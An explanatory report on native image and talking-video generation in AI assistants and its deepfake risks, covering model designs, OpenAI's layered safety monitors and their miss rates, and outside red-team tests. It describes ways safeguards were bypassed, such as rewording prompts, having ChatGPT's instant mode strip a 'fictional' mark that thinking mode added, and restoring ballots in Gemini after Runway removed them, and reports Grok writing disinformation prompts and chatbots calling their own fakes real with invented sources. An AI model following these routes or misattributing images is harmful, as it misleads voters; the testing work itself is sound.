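# AI-generated images and talking video in everyday assistants, and the risks of deepfakes and misinformation

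## How assistants came to make pictures and talking video

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or video in response to requests in ordinary language. Until 2025, text and images mostly came from separate programs, even when a user could reach both in the same chat window. Since then, OpenAI, which makes the assistant ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, have built image making into the model that handles the conversation. This is called native image generation. Video models have meanwhile moved to joint audio-video generation, in which one process produces both moving pictures and matching sound, including speech.

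People make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the versions sold to developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). That figure covers images of every kind and doesn't measure how many show real people or mislead anyone.

### Altered and generated media

A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that realistically shows a real person, place or event doing something it did not do or being something it was not. A photorealistic portrait of someone who never existed is not a deepfake because its subject is not real, though it may be just as useful for fraud. An obvious cartoon of a head of state is not one either, because it is not realistic. A convincing photograph of a real bridge destroyed by bombs is a deepfake if the bridge is still standing. The definition does not depend on intent, so it also covers film footage in which a studio puts an actor's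 face over a stunt double's with the actor's permission.

The older techniques start from a genuine recording. Face-swap software replaces the face in existing footage with someone else's and keeps the body, setting and movement. Lip-sync software keeps the face but redraws the mouth to fit new words. Voice-cloning software uses a sample of someone's speech to produce sentences the person never spoke, in that person's voice. The result is new audio rather than an edit of the sample, but forgers often lay it over existing footage.

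A fully generated scene needs no footage. The user writes a prompt (a description of what is wanted), and the model supplies the people, the room, the light and the movement of the camera. A journalist checking a suspicious clip can compare an altered video with the original if it can be found, but a generated scene has no original. Forgers also no longer need footage of roughly the right action, as they would for a face swap. They need only a description and, if the target is a private person, a photograph. Even the photograph may be unnecessary if the target is famous. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the risks of the image generator the company released that March, the generator can in many instances depict a public figure from a text prompt alone.

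### From noise to picture, and token by token

Nearly all of these products rely on two methods. One is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and then makes new ones by starting from pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images, and its approach is still the clearest introduction to diffusion.

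Training begins with a real picture. The program picks a step number at random between 1 and 1,000 and mixes the picture with random static:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

The value of a falls as the step number rises. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, a is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when almost nothing of the picture is left. The neural network receives the mixture and the step number and tries to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise.

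To make a new picture, the program fills a canvas with random noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise (except at the last step). Broad shapes form first and fine details last. The steps have to be small so that undoing each one is a statistical problem simple enough for a network to learn.

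A network trained this way on photographs of bedrooms produces pictures of bedrooms without any text prompt. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that later systems add a text encoder, a second network that converts the prompt into numbers that steer the denoising. Many systems also denoise a compressed version of the picture and then expand it into pixels, because working on full-size pixels takes a lot of computing.

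An autoregressive model works the way a chatbot writes. It produces a sequence one token at a time, a token being a unit from a fixed vocabulary, and it predicts each token from all the tokens before it. For a picture with a given caption the probabilities multiply along the sequence:

p(picture) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Text already comes in tokens, but a picture has to be converted into them. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the paper on OpenAI's first DALL·E model, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. This reduces 196,608 colour values to 1,024 tokens. They then placed up to 256 caption tokens in front of the picture tokens. A second network, with 12 billion parameters, learned to continue such sequences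 by training on 250 million captioned images. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels.

Ramesh and colleagues noted that when their system only compressed a real photograph and restored it, details such as the writing on a storefront or the texture of a cat's fur could be distorted. Some of the garbled lettering in early AI pictures may therefore have come from compression rather than the prediction of tokens. In most of their tests, the team also generated 512 candidates for each caption and kept the one that another model ranked best, so their published samples look better than single attempts would have.

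OpenAI later moved DALL·E to diffusion, then returned to autoregressive generation in March 2025. It describes the image generator of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E. Two months later, Zhao and colleagues still judged autoregressive models to be behind diffusion models in picture quality. But autoregressive models were attractive because they share a structure with language models, so one system can in principle read, reason and draw.

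It is less certain how GPT-4o turns tokens into pixels. One demonstration picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer (the network design behind language models) and a diffusion stage to pixels, but this is only a hint. *BLIP3-o* (2025) hypothesizes that GPT-4o uses a pipeline like this and adopts the same design for an open model. According to *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026), such hybrids are appealing because the autoregressive part handles what the picture should mean, while the diffusion part reconstructs the image.

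### A prompt passed between two models

A hybrid still differs from a chatbot that passes the request to a separate image model. *MANZANO* (2025) makes this distinction for research systems, stating that when a language model delegates the picture to a separate diffusion decoder, it has no native ability to make images. ChatGPT's first image feature relied on delegation. OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT for paying customers on 19 October 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023).

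The user typed an idea, ChatGPT expanded it into a detailed prompt, and DALL·E 3 drew from the prompt. ChatGPT sent DALL·E 3 only text, so an uploaded photograph could reach the image model only as a written description. When the user asked for a change, ChatGPT reworded the prompt and DALL·E 3 drew the picture again, so a face or background that nobody had mentioned could come out different. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* already called this arrangement "built natively on ChatGPT", so company wording does not reliably show how the models are connected.

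Image models were weak at rendering text, though the companies selling them gave different accounts of how weak. OpenAI promised reliable text, hands and faces in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*. About a year and a half later, Kampf and Brichtova (2025) wrote for Google in *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation* that most image models still misspelled or mangled long passages. They were advertising a rival product, but OpenAI also presented legible text as an advance in its launch post that month.

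These models produced silent video. When Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025, Collins (2025) wrote in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* that the company's video model could generate sound "for the first time". Before that, someone who wanted a generated figure to talk had to get a voice from one program, match the lips to it with another and combine the results.

### What integration changed for the user

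With native generation, earlier pictures stay in the conversation, and the assistant can use them to make the next one. OpenAI demonstrated this with a photograph of a cat. The first request added a detective's hat and a monocle. Later requests turned the result into a video game scene, widened it to show the cat walking through a steampunk Manhattan, and added a menu screen with the cat's equipment and quests. It remained the same cat throughout. Not every edit worked at the first try. According to OpenAI's labels, the first two pictures took one attempt each, the third took two and the last took eight.

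The same release also made text in images legible. One sample, the best of about eight attempts, shows two witches reading a pole crowded with plausible parking signs. OpenAI also reported that the model could keep track of 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, where other systems struggled with five to eight. Legible text probably matters more for deception than the number of objects, because a forged receipt, street sign or news caption is worthless if its words are unreadable.

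The use of uploaded photographs bears most directly on deepfakes. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, gave ChatGPT a selfie and asked it to turn the picture into a selfie with a bear. The result spoiled the lettering on his T-shirt and added a second earphone, but he was still clearly recognisable. He needed only one short sentence for work that used to require an image editor and some skill. OpenAI has since worked on such faults, and it advertises Images 2.5 as better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs and at leaving alone whatever the user did not ask to change. Both abilities are useful for product photographs and necessary for a convincing false picture of a real person.

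Willison's picture also falls between the two classes of media described above, because the face came from a genuine photograph and the model generated the bear. Video can now combine real and generated material in the same way. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a model that accepts text, images, sound and video together and edits a user's own footage by conversation. In one example, a mirror ripples like liquid when someone touches it, and the person's arm turns to reflective glass. The same tool can now alter and generate media, so a checker has to ask which parts of a clip are real.

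Speech no longer requires a second tool either. Collins says Veo 3 produces sounds such as street noise, birdsong and dialogue between characters along with the picture, and claims its lip movements are accurate. A user can describe a short scene, including spoken lines, and receive a finished clip.

Although image generation is integrated into the assistant, OpenAI still describes GPT-4o's image generator as a tool that the chat model calls, and the chat model can refuse to call it. This lets the company stop a request before any picture is made.

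### Products from March 2025 to November 2026

- 12 March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation, for developers
- 25 March 2025: 4o image generation in ChatGPT
- April 2025: gpt-image-1, OpenAI's version for developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*
- 20 May 2025: Veo 3
- Late summer 2025: Google's Nano Banana
- September 2025: OpenAI's Sora app
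- 16 December 2025: GPT Image 1.5, announced in OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025)
- Early 2026: Nano Banana 2, also in Neowin's account
- April 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.0, a date from iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sketch* (2026)
- 19 May 2026: Gemini Omni Flash, at Google's I/O conference, as reported in The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026)
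- 8 September 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.5
- 5 November 2026: Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced by Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*

Grok, the assistant on the social network X, also made and edited images during this period.

### Three responses

Companies, researchers and lawmakers have responded to these products mainly with detectors, provenance information and visible labels. A detector is software that estimates whether media is synthetic from the content alone, without relying on a planted mark. Provenance is information about where a file came from and how someone made or edited it. It may be attached as cryptographically signed metadata, as with Content Credentials, or accompany an invisible watermark in the pixels or sound, such as Google's SynthID. A visible label is a mark or notice that tells viewers the content was made by AI.

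## ChatGPT's image generator and its rivals: what is screened and what gets through

Detectors, provenance information and visible labels deal with pictures that already exist. The company that runs a generator can act earlier, by refusing to make a picture or by holding it back before the user sees it. How much this prevents depends on what the company forbids and how reliably its checks enforce those rules. OpenAI has changed both its rules and its checks since March 2025.

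### Who may appear in a picture

In January 2024, before the US presidential election, OpenAI announced that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports that a month later the company joined Meta, Twitter and others in pledging to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The ban was crude and ruled out plenty of harmless satire, but a program could apply it without judging anyone's intentions.

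OpenAI loosened the rule when it launched GPT-4o's image generator. Public figures were no longer excluded by default and had to fill in a form if they did not want to appear in ChatGPT's pictures. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, a former head of model behaviour at the company, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

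The same article describes a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. ChatGPT produced pictures of about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift and Grok refused nobody, though neither produced a recognisable Zohran Mamdani. Gemini had been one of the strictest products until Google released a new image model that October. Gemini then made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift, among others.

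Asking for a picture of a senator at a protest is a mild test, because the picture may be harmless or a serious lie, depending on the protest and the caption. The Tow Center's results therefore show which companies had dropped the blanket ban, but are weaker evidence of whose tools would make the worst fakes.

OpenAI still banned certain kinds of images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and the company's tests, warns that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. It says that political and sexual imagery of real people of this kind violates OpenAI's policies. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeats the warning almost word for word. To enforce the ban, a person or program has to judge whether an image of Vance at a protest, for example, is a political deepfake. ChatGPT's checks allowed such an image in October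 2025.

### What OpenAI discloses about the models

In March 2025 OpenAI described image making as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, which lets the generator use everything the model knows. Later system cards add little about the architecture. The Images 2.0 card describes a new thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools while making the picture. It can search the web and produce several images from one prompt. Instant mode skips this work. The card does not explain how the model turns its plan into pixels.

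OpenAI describes the training data for the two Images 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, in broad terms. The data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and OpenAI filtered it to reduce personal information and explicit material. Outsiders can't tell from this description how many photographs of a given politician the models learned from, so they have to test the generator to find out what it will do.

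### One request, three checks

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a county election worker and asks ChatGPT to show her pushing ballots into a rubbish bin. Three layers of screening apply to the request.

The first safeguard works before the image generator receives anything. In Images 2.0, safety classifiers (programs trained to sort requests into permitted and forbidden) screen the request, and ChatGPT refuses if they flag it as breaking policy. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal. In Images 2.5, checks based on a large language model do this screening.

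If the request passes, a second model checks all the text and images about to enter the generator, including the uploaded photograph. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the company's content policies, and it can stop the process before an image is generated. In this example, the photograph of a woman at a desk is innocent, and the wording could be too, if the user asks only for a bin beside her and some envelopes in her hand. The problem is the combination, so this request calls for the check that Images 2.5 adds, which analyzes input images and prompts together to look for malicious edits.

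In the third layer, the monitor checks the finished picture and blocks it from the user if it finds a violation. OpenAI also monitors use offline, but a later review cannot withdraw a picture that someone has already saved and posted.

None of these layers can establish whether the event took place. The monitor receives a request and a plausible photograph of a woman with some envelopes, and must infer from them whether someone intends to deceive.

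### How many forbidden images escaped Images 2.0

OpenAI tested the layers by writing prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It let the model generate the pictures, and an automated grader judged each one ten times and took the consensus. For every picture that broke policy, OpenAI checked whether the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught it.

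| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3% of violations) | 357 (76.9% of violations) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2% of violations) | 222 (47.8% of violations) |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1% of violations) | 406 (87.5% of violations) |
| Escaped both layers | 27 (3.9% of violations) | 58 (12.5% of violations) |
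| Escaped, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode has the larger total because its first run produced too few violations, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough. Its 6,944 images therefore include repeated tests of the same prompts.

On the catch rate alone, thinking mode looks much worse. Its layers missed one forbidden picture in eight, while those of instant mode missed about one in 25. But the share of unsafe pictures that would reach a user is the product of two numbers, the share of pictures that break policy and the share of those that escape:

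instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87%

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

In thinking mode, the layers missed about three times as large a share of violations, but there were less than a third as many violations. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead. Much of the protection therefore happens inside the generator.

The catch rate may be lower in thinking mode because the remaining cases are harder, rather than because the layers work badly. If the model defuses the blatant requests itself, the pictures that still break policy are likely to be ambiguous ones, which any checker would find harder to catch. This would account for the steep fall in the prompt layer's share, from 77% to 48%, but OpenAI did not test the explanation.

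In instant mode, the prompt layer was a useful second check, catching 60 of the 87 violations that the image layer missed, or 69%. Its catch rate was higher, at 78%, for violations that the image layer also caught. The two layers therefore share some weaknesses, but the overlap is modest.

All the results in the table depend on the automated grader, so any misleading picture it wrongly passed counts as a safe output. The card gives no figure for harmless pictures that the layers block by mistake, and no separate figure for uploaded photographs, which matter most to private people. The 0.87% can't be extended to the 3 billion images that people make each week, because OpenAI wrote these prompts to break its rules and most users aren't trying to break them.

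### Images 2.5 against its predecessor

For the September 2026 release, OpenAI tested both new models on a set of adversarial prompts, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. The table shows the share of prompts for which an unsafe image reached the user, overall and in the policy areas most relevant to real people and politics.

| | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
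| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Overall, Sunburst let through a third less than Images 2.0, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing two systems on the same prompts. The test sets aside the prompts on which both systems did equally well or badly, then counts how often each did better on the rest. If the two counts are close, chance can explain the difference. OpenAI writes that the "minor regressions" of the new models are not significant, which is true of the rise in the wrongdoing row, but the improvements are not significant either.

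Some rows must be based on very small counts. The political percentages are consistent with a set of 282 prompts, with three unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, one from Sunburst and two from Flare. One more or one fewer unsafe picture would change the result considerably.

Some other differences were statistically significant. Across all prompts, both new models drew a safe picture more often than Images 2.0 did (77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, against 75.2%), and the safety layers blocked correspondingly fewer. This continues the move towards a generator that avoids the violation itself. However, a few of the significant differences may be due to chance, because OpenAI made many comparisons and did not correct for their number.

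Comparisons between the April and September cards mean little, so the rise from 0.87% to 1.09% is not good evidence that screening got worse. Images 2.0, the baseline in the September card, scored 0.87% and 0.84% in April but 1.64% in September. Harder prompts or a stricter grader could produce such a jump. The units also differ, since the April figures are shares of generated images, including repeated runs, and the September figures are shares of prompts. The September card does not give the number of prompts or the mode in which the baseline ran, and OpenAI limits its findings to one fixed test set and to the models and safeguards as configured for the test.

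### Outside tests from 2024 and 2025

Most tests by people outside the companies simply check whether a product will make a convincing false picture. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, ran such a test for its report *Fake Image Factories*. Its researchers tried 40 text prompts on each of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and obtained election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs.

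In half of the runs, the researchers asked for images of Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and in the other half for images of election fraud or voter intimidation. If a plain request failed, they could reword it, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) counted a run as a safety failure if either version produced a realistic and misleading image. WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* reports that at least two researchers had to agree that the picture looked realistic and had no obvious errors. Successful prompts included one for Biden lying in a hospital bed and another for boxes of ballots in a dumpster.

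The difference between the two halves is more useful today than the 41% figure. Every tool was vulnerable to the prompts about voting, but only some were vulnerable to those about candidates. A rule against drawing named politicians evidently worked where a company enforced it, but it did not prevent fake images of voting, such as a dumpster full of ballots.

A follow-up a few months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II*, confirms the first part. It tested whether Midjourney and ChatGPT would make misleading pictures of US and European politicians. Midjourney had promised to block images of the two presidential candidates, but failed to do so in half of the tests about them. Across all the politicians, Midjourney failed 40% of the time and ChatGPT only about 3%, Space Daily reported. The test used an older ChatGPT that relied on DALL·E and banned images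 of real people, so the 3% figure does not apply to the product that replaced it.

Google's generator did far worse in a later test. Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025, and within two weeks Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) had tested it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked it to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced images advancing all 30. The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* reports that fake images of historical events were similarly easy to make. Its reporters used the free version and asked for a man with a rifle hidden in the bushes of Dealey Plaza, the site of President Kennedy's assassination. They did not mention Kennedy, but the generator made the scene and added the date without being asked. The knowledge of the world that makes an integrated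 model useful also made the forgery more convincing.

NewsGuard asked for pictures to support claims it already knew were false. A perfect score therefore shows that Google's tool did not resist that kind of request, but Google may still have screened other kinds.

### The Brennan Center's tests, February to October 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, conducted the most extensive outside study of this period. Its researchers worked on the study from February to August 2026, published it in August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, and repeated parts of it in the autumn before the midterm elections.

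They tested text first, posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They put false claims to six chatbots and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected every claim. The details in their answers were less reliable. Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors.

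The results for images were different. The researchers first asked the chatbots how to make false election content as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. They then asked for a hundred ready-made prompts that would work in any image tool. Most chatbots declined on the grounds that this would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote all hundred. Its reply included a statement that some could lead to civil unrest, but that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, Grok wrote the prompts without that remark.

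With this material, every tool in the study produced convincing fakes. One picture showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. A memo on official-looking federal letterhead reported millions of ineligible voters. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added convincing, unrequested details, such as government seals and real officials. He also remarked on how good the lettering had become. A couple of years earlier, garbled text might have exposed the memo as fake.

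Norden said each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. This shows that the safeguards had gaps, but it isn't a failure rate and can't be compared with OpenAI's 1%.

#### Fast and slow modes

ChatGPT's clearest weakness appeared when the researchers switched between its modes. They asked the thinking version for a federal agency document showing a cover-up of election fraud. It declined and offered instead a document marked as fake and issued by a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, then gave the result to the instant version and asked it to remove the mark and change the name to the Department of Homeland Security. It did so at once. Ahmed describes a Homeland Security memo for which the thinking version offered a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark and then refused to remove it, but the instant version removed it.

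OpenAI's cards describe the same behaviour as a safeguard. Thinking mode keeps its violations down by turning forbidden requests into harmless ones, and a memo from an invented department would presumably count as a safe output. A test of single prompts stops at that point. But a forger can keep the harmless document, with its convincing layout and seal, and then ask for a small correction to the heading, which looks trivial as a separate request.

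#### Refusals that another tool reversed

Something similar happened when the researchers used two companies' tools in turn. They asked Runway, which sells tools for generating images and video, for a picture of a person tampering with mail ballots. It produced the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. Runway had no control over this second step, and Google's checks were applied only to a small edit of a finished picture.

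Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one. The argument for partial refusals is that many people who ask for a borderline picture have a legitimate purpose and can use a modified version. That argument is weaker for documents and staged photographs, where the safe version is nearly complete and lacks only a word or an object.

#### Assistants that did not recognise their own pictures

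The researchers also gave the false content back to the chatbots and asked whether it was authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. According to Norden, some replies linked a generated picture to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. A user who checks a suspicious picture with a chatbot may therefore be told that it is real and given a false source.

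From February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact routinely put neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims its reporters were investigating. Grok said that an AI-generated image of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity showed the real scene of an arson attack in London that March.

A chatbot can fail to recognise an image it made, because it has no particular advantage over anyone else when it only looks at the picture. It generally has no record of images it made in other people's conversations. An invisible watermark helps only if the assistant runs the software that reads it, which may be a separate product. Indicator reported that OpenAI announced one such verification tool in May 2026.

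A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies to put provenance data into the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. The Brennan Center then repeated the recognition test. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not check for this data. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini, the exception, read the metadata, did better than before, and presented what it found as one piece of information rather than a verdict. That caution is right, because an image without provenance data may still be AI-generated.

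#### What had changed by October

In October, Ahmed and Doyle ran their image prompts again on six generators. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026), they report real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. In the spring, ChatGPT had sometimes answered prompts about election fraud with realistic fakes, but now it answered them with cartoons. The safety gap between its fast and slow modes had also closed, with the fast one drawing the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon and the slow one refusing to make it.

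Two products' safeguards had weakened. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though they kept an invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other three products had changed little.

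The title "More willing than ever" fits only some of these results. Meta AI's executive order clearly shows greater willingness. Gemini was already making such pictures in the spring, but their quality and whether viewers could see a label had changed. ChatGPT had become less willing.

The retest came after OpenAI released Images 2.5, so the new check on malicious edits may explain part of OpenAI's improvement. A special rule for the election season could also explain it. Readers could not have seen the change in the political row of OpenAI's card, which shows a difference of only one or two pictures.

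### Why company and outside results differ

OpenAI reports that about 99% of prompts written to defeat its safeguards end safely. The Brennan Center got convincing fakes from every tool it tried, and NewsGuard got 30 out of 30 from Google's tool. The results differ partly because the organizations tested different companies' products at different times, and partly because OpenAI defines failure differently from the other two.

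OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, while outside testers count pictures that look real and would mislead. In the September test, 89.4% of the political prompts given to Images 2.0 produced a picture that the grader judged safe, although OpenAI had written all of those prompts to elicit a violation. Many of the pictures were no doubt harmless, but a researcher looking for election disinformation might have found usable fakes among them.

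The picture of ballots in a dumpster, for example, contains no identifiable person, violence or nudity, and it could illustrate a novel or a training course for election staff. It becomes disinformation when someone posts it with the name of a county and a date, but the screening layers never process that caption. A picture of Biden in a hospital bed is much easier to screen because the request names him.

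OpenAI's overall figure also combines political prompts with sexual, violent and hateful ones, so it is a poor guide to how well the layers block the political prompts that worry election officials. Sexual prompts are comparatively easy to block. For Images 2.0, the layers stopped 87.6% of them, against 9.6% of the political ones.

A low failure rate per prompt offers less protection than it seems to, because a forger can keep trying and needs only one good picture. OpenAI scores each prompt by its result, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate allowed a second wording and the Brennan Center carried pictures from one tool to another. If every attempt at a forbidden picture had an independent 0.87% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts never work and a skilled user learns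 from refusals.

OpenAI and advocacy groups also each choose what to test. OpenAI writes the prompts, trains the monitor and runs the grader. Advocacy groups look for failures and have a strong incentive to publish the most striking ones. Neither measures how often people make such pictures in ordinary use. EconoTimes notes that the responses to the Brennan Center's test prompts don't show how many voters saw such pictures or changed their minds.

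Ahmed wants companies to treat elections with extra caution and apply their rules equally in every mode. Companies had political reasons to hesitate. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content, while critics on the right accused them of building models biased against conservatives, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Norden told Hendrix that the website that once held the companies' 2024 pledge seemed to have disappeared.

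OpenAI's switch to cartoons shows that a company can stop making realistic pictures of election fraud with little technical difficulty, and without first working out who intends to deceive. But a county office preparing a poster against ballot tampering also gets a cartoon, and OpenAI's system cards don't report how often its safeguards turn away users like that.

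## Google's Veo 3 and Gemini Omni: video that speaks

A fake picture of ballots in a dumpster needs a caption to tie it to a particular election. In a video with speech, a reporter in the scene can name the county and the date, so the false claim stays with the clip when people repost it. But the user usually has to type that claim into the prompt, which gives the screening layers a chance to catch it.

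Google brought talking video to a wide public with Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Within two months, people had made tens of millions of videos with it, according to Google's *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025).

### Making picture and sound in one process

The simplest way to add sound is to have one model make a silent video and a second model generate audio to fit it. *MOVA* (2026), a paper on synchronized video and audio, includes such a pipeline as a baseline, with WAN2.1 making the video and MMAudio the sound. Each model can specialise, but the second cannot change the video, so if a speaker's mouth makes the wrong shapes for a line, no soundtrack can fit both the mouth and the script.

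HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *LTX-2* that picture and sound depend on each other. Speech mostly determines how the lips move, while the room in the picture determines how the voice echoes. A pipeline that generates one before the other therefore makes the first without information from the second.

Veo 3 avoids this by removing noise from picture and sound together. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* only outlines the method, so the details below come from LTX-2, a model from the company Lightricks that follows the same outline. Its developers have published the design, the code and the trained parameters.

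LTX-2 first compresses video and sound into latent representations using two autoencoders, networks that learn to shrink data and restore it. Each video token has a position across the frame, down the frame and in time, while a sound token has only a position in time. The sound autoencoder works from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and turns every twenty-fifth of a second of stereo sound into one token of 128 numbers. At LTX-2's rate of 16,000 samples a second, that interval holds 640 samples in each channel, or 1,280 in total, so the token is a tenth of the size. A 15-second clip needs about 375 sound tokens.

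During training, the program mixes noise into both halves of a real clip, and a transformer learns to reverse the process. LTX-2 uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion training described earlier. In its usual form, with t running from 0 to 1:

noisy latent = (1 − t) × clean latent + t × noise

The network predicts the difference between the noise and the clean latent, which is the direction the noise pushed the data. To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise in both halves and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Both halves are finished at the same time, so each can adjust to the other along the way.

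The transformer has a video stream with 14 billion parameters and a sound stream with 5 billion. In every block of layers, the tokens of each stream first exchange information among themselves, then take in the prompt, and then take in the other stream. The last exchange is what makes lips, voice and room agree. It uses cross-attention, which updates each video token with a weighted mixture of the sound tokens:

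update = w₁ × sound 1 + w₂ × sound 2 + w₃ × sound 3 + …, where the weights add up to 1

The mixture uses a transformed copy of each token, with weights that depend on how well the two tokens match. For this exchange between picture and sound, LTX-2 gives the tokens only their positions in time, so a patch of video in which the lips close can match the "b" or "p" from the same moment. The same calculation also carries information from picture to sound, so a bare tiled room can give the voice an echo. HaCohen and colleagues plotted the weights and saw the attention follow a moving vehicle, shift from one speaker to another, and settle on the lips in a close-up.

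LTX-2 then exaggerates these influences. At each step, each stream makes a full prediction F, a prediction P without the prompt, and a prediction O without the other stream. It combines them like this:

final prediction = F + a × (F − P) + b × (F − O)

The first bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the second is the difference the other stream makes. Lightricks sets both a and b to 3 for video, and sets a to 7 and b to 3 for sound. HaCohen and colleagues observed that a larger b made sound and picture match more closely, though they give no measurements of the effect.

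Finally, one decoder turns the video latents into frames. Another turns the sound latents into a spectrogram, which a separate network turns into a waveform.

The model learns to speak a written line because its training captions transcribe the dialogue and identify the speaker, language and accent. When a scene has several people, it sometimes assigns a line to the wrong person, and beyond about 20 seconds the sound and picture can go out of sync.

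### What Google has not published

Google has disclosed that Veo 3 uses a transformer to remove noise from both audio and video latents, that Gemini models captioned the training data, and that filters removed unsafe and personal material from that data. Google's report does not give the number of parameters, the design of the layers, the degree of compression or the sources of the training videos. It also doesn't explain how the audio and video latents influence each other, so LTX-2 shows one way such a model can work, but Veo 3 may be built differently.

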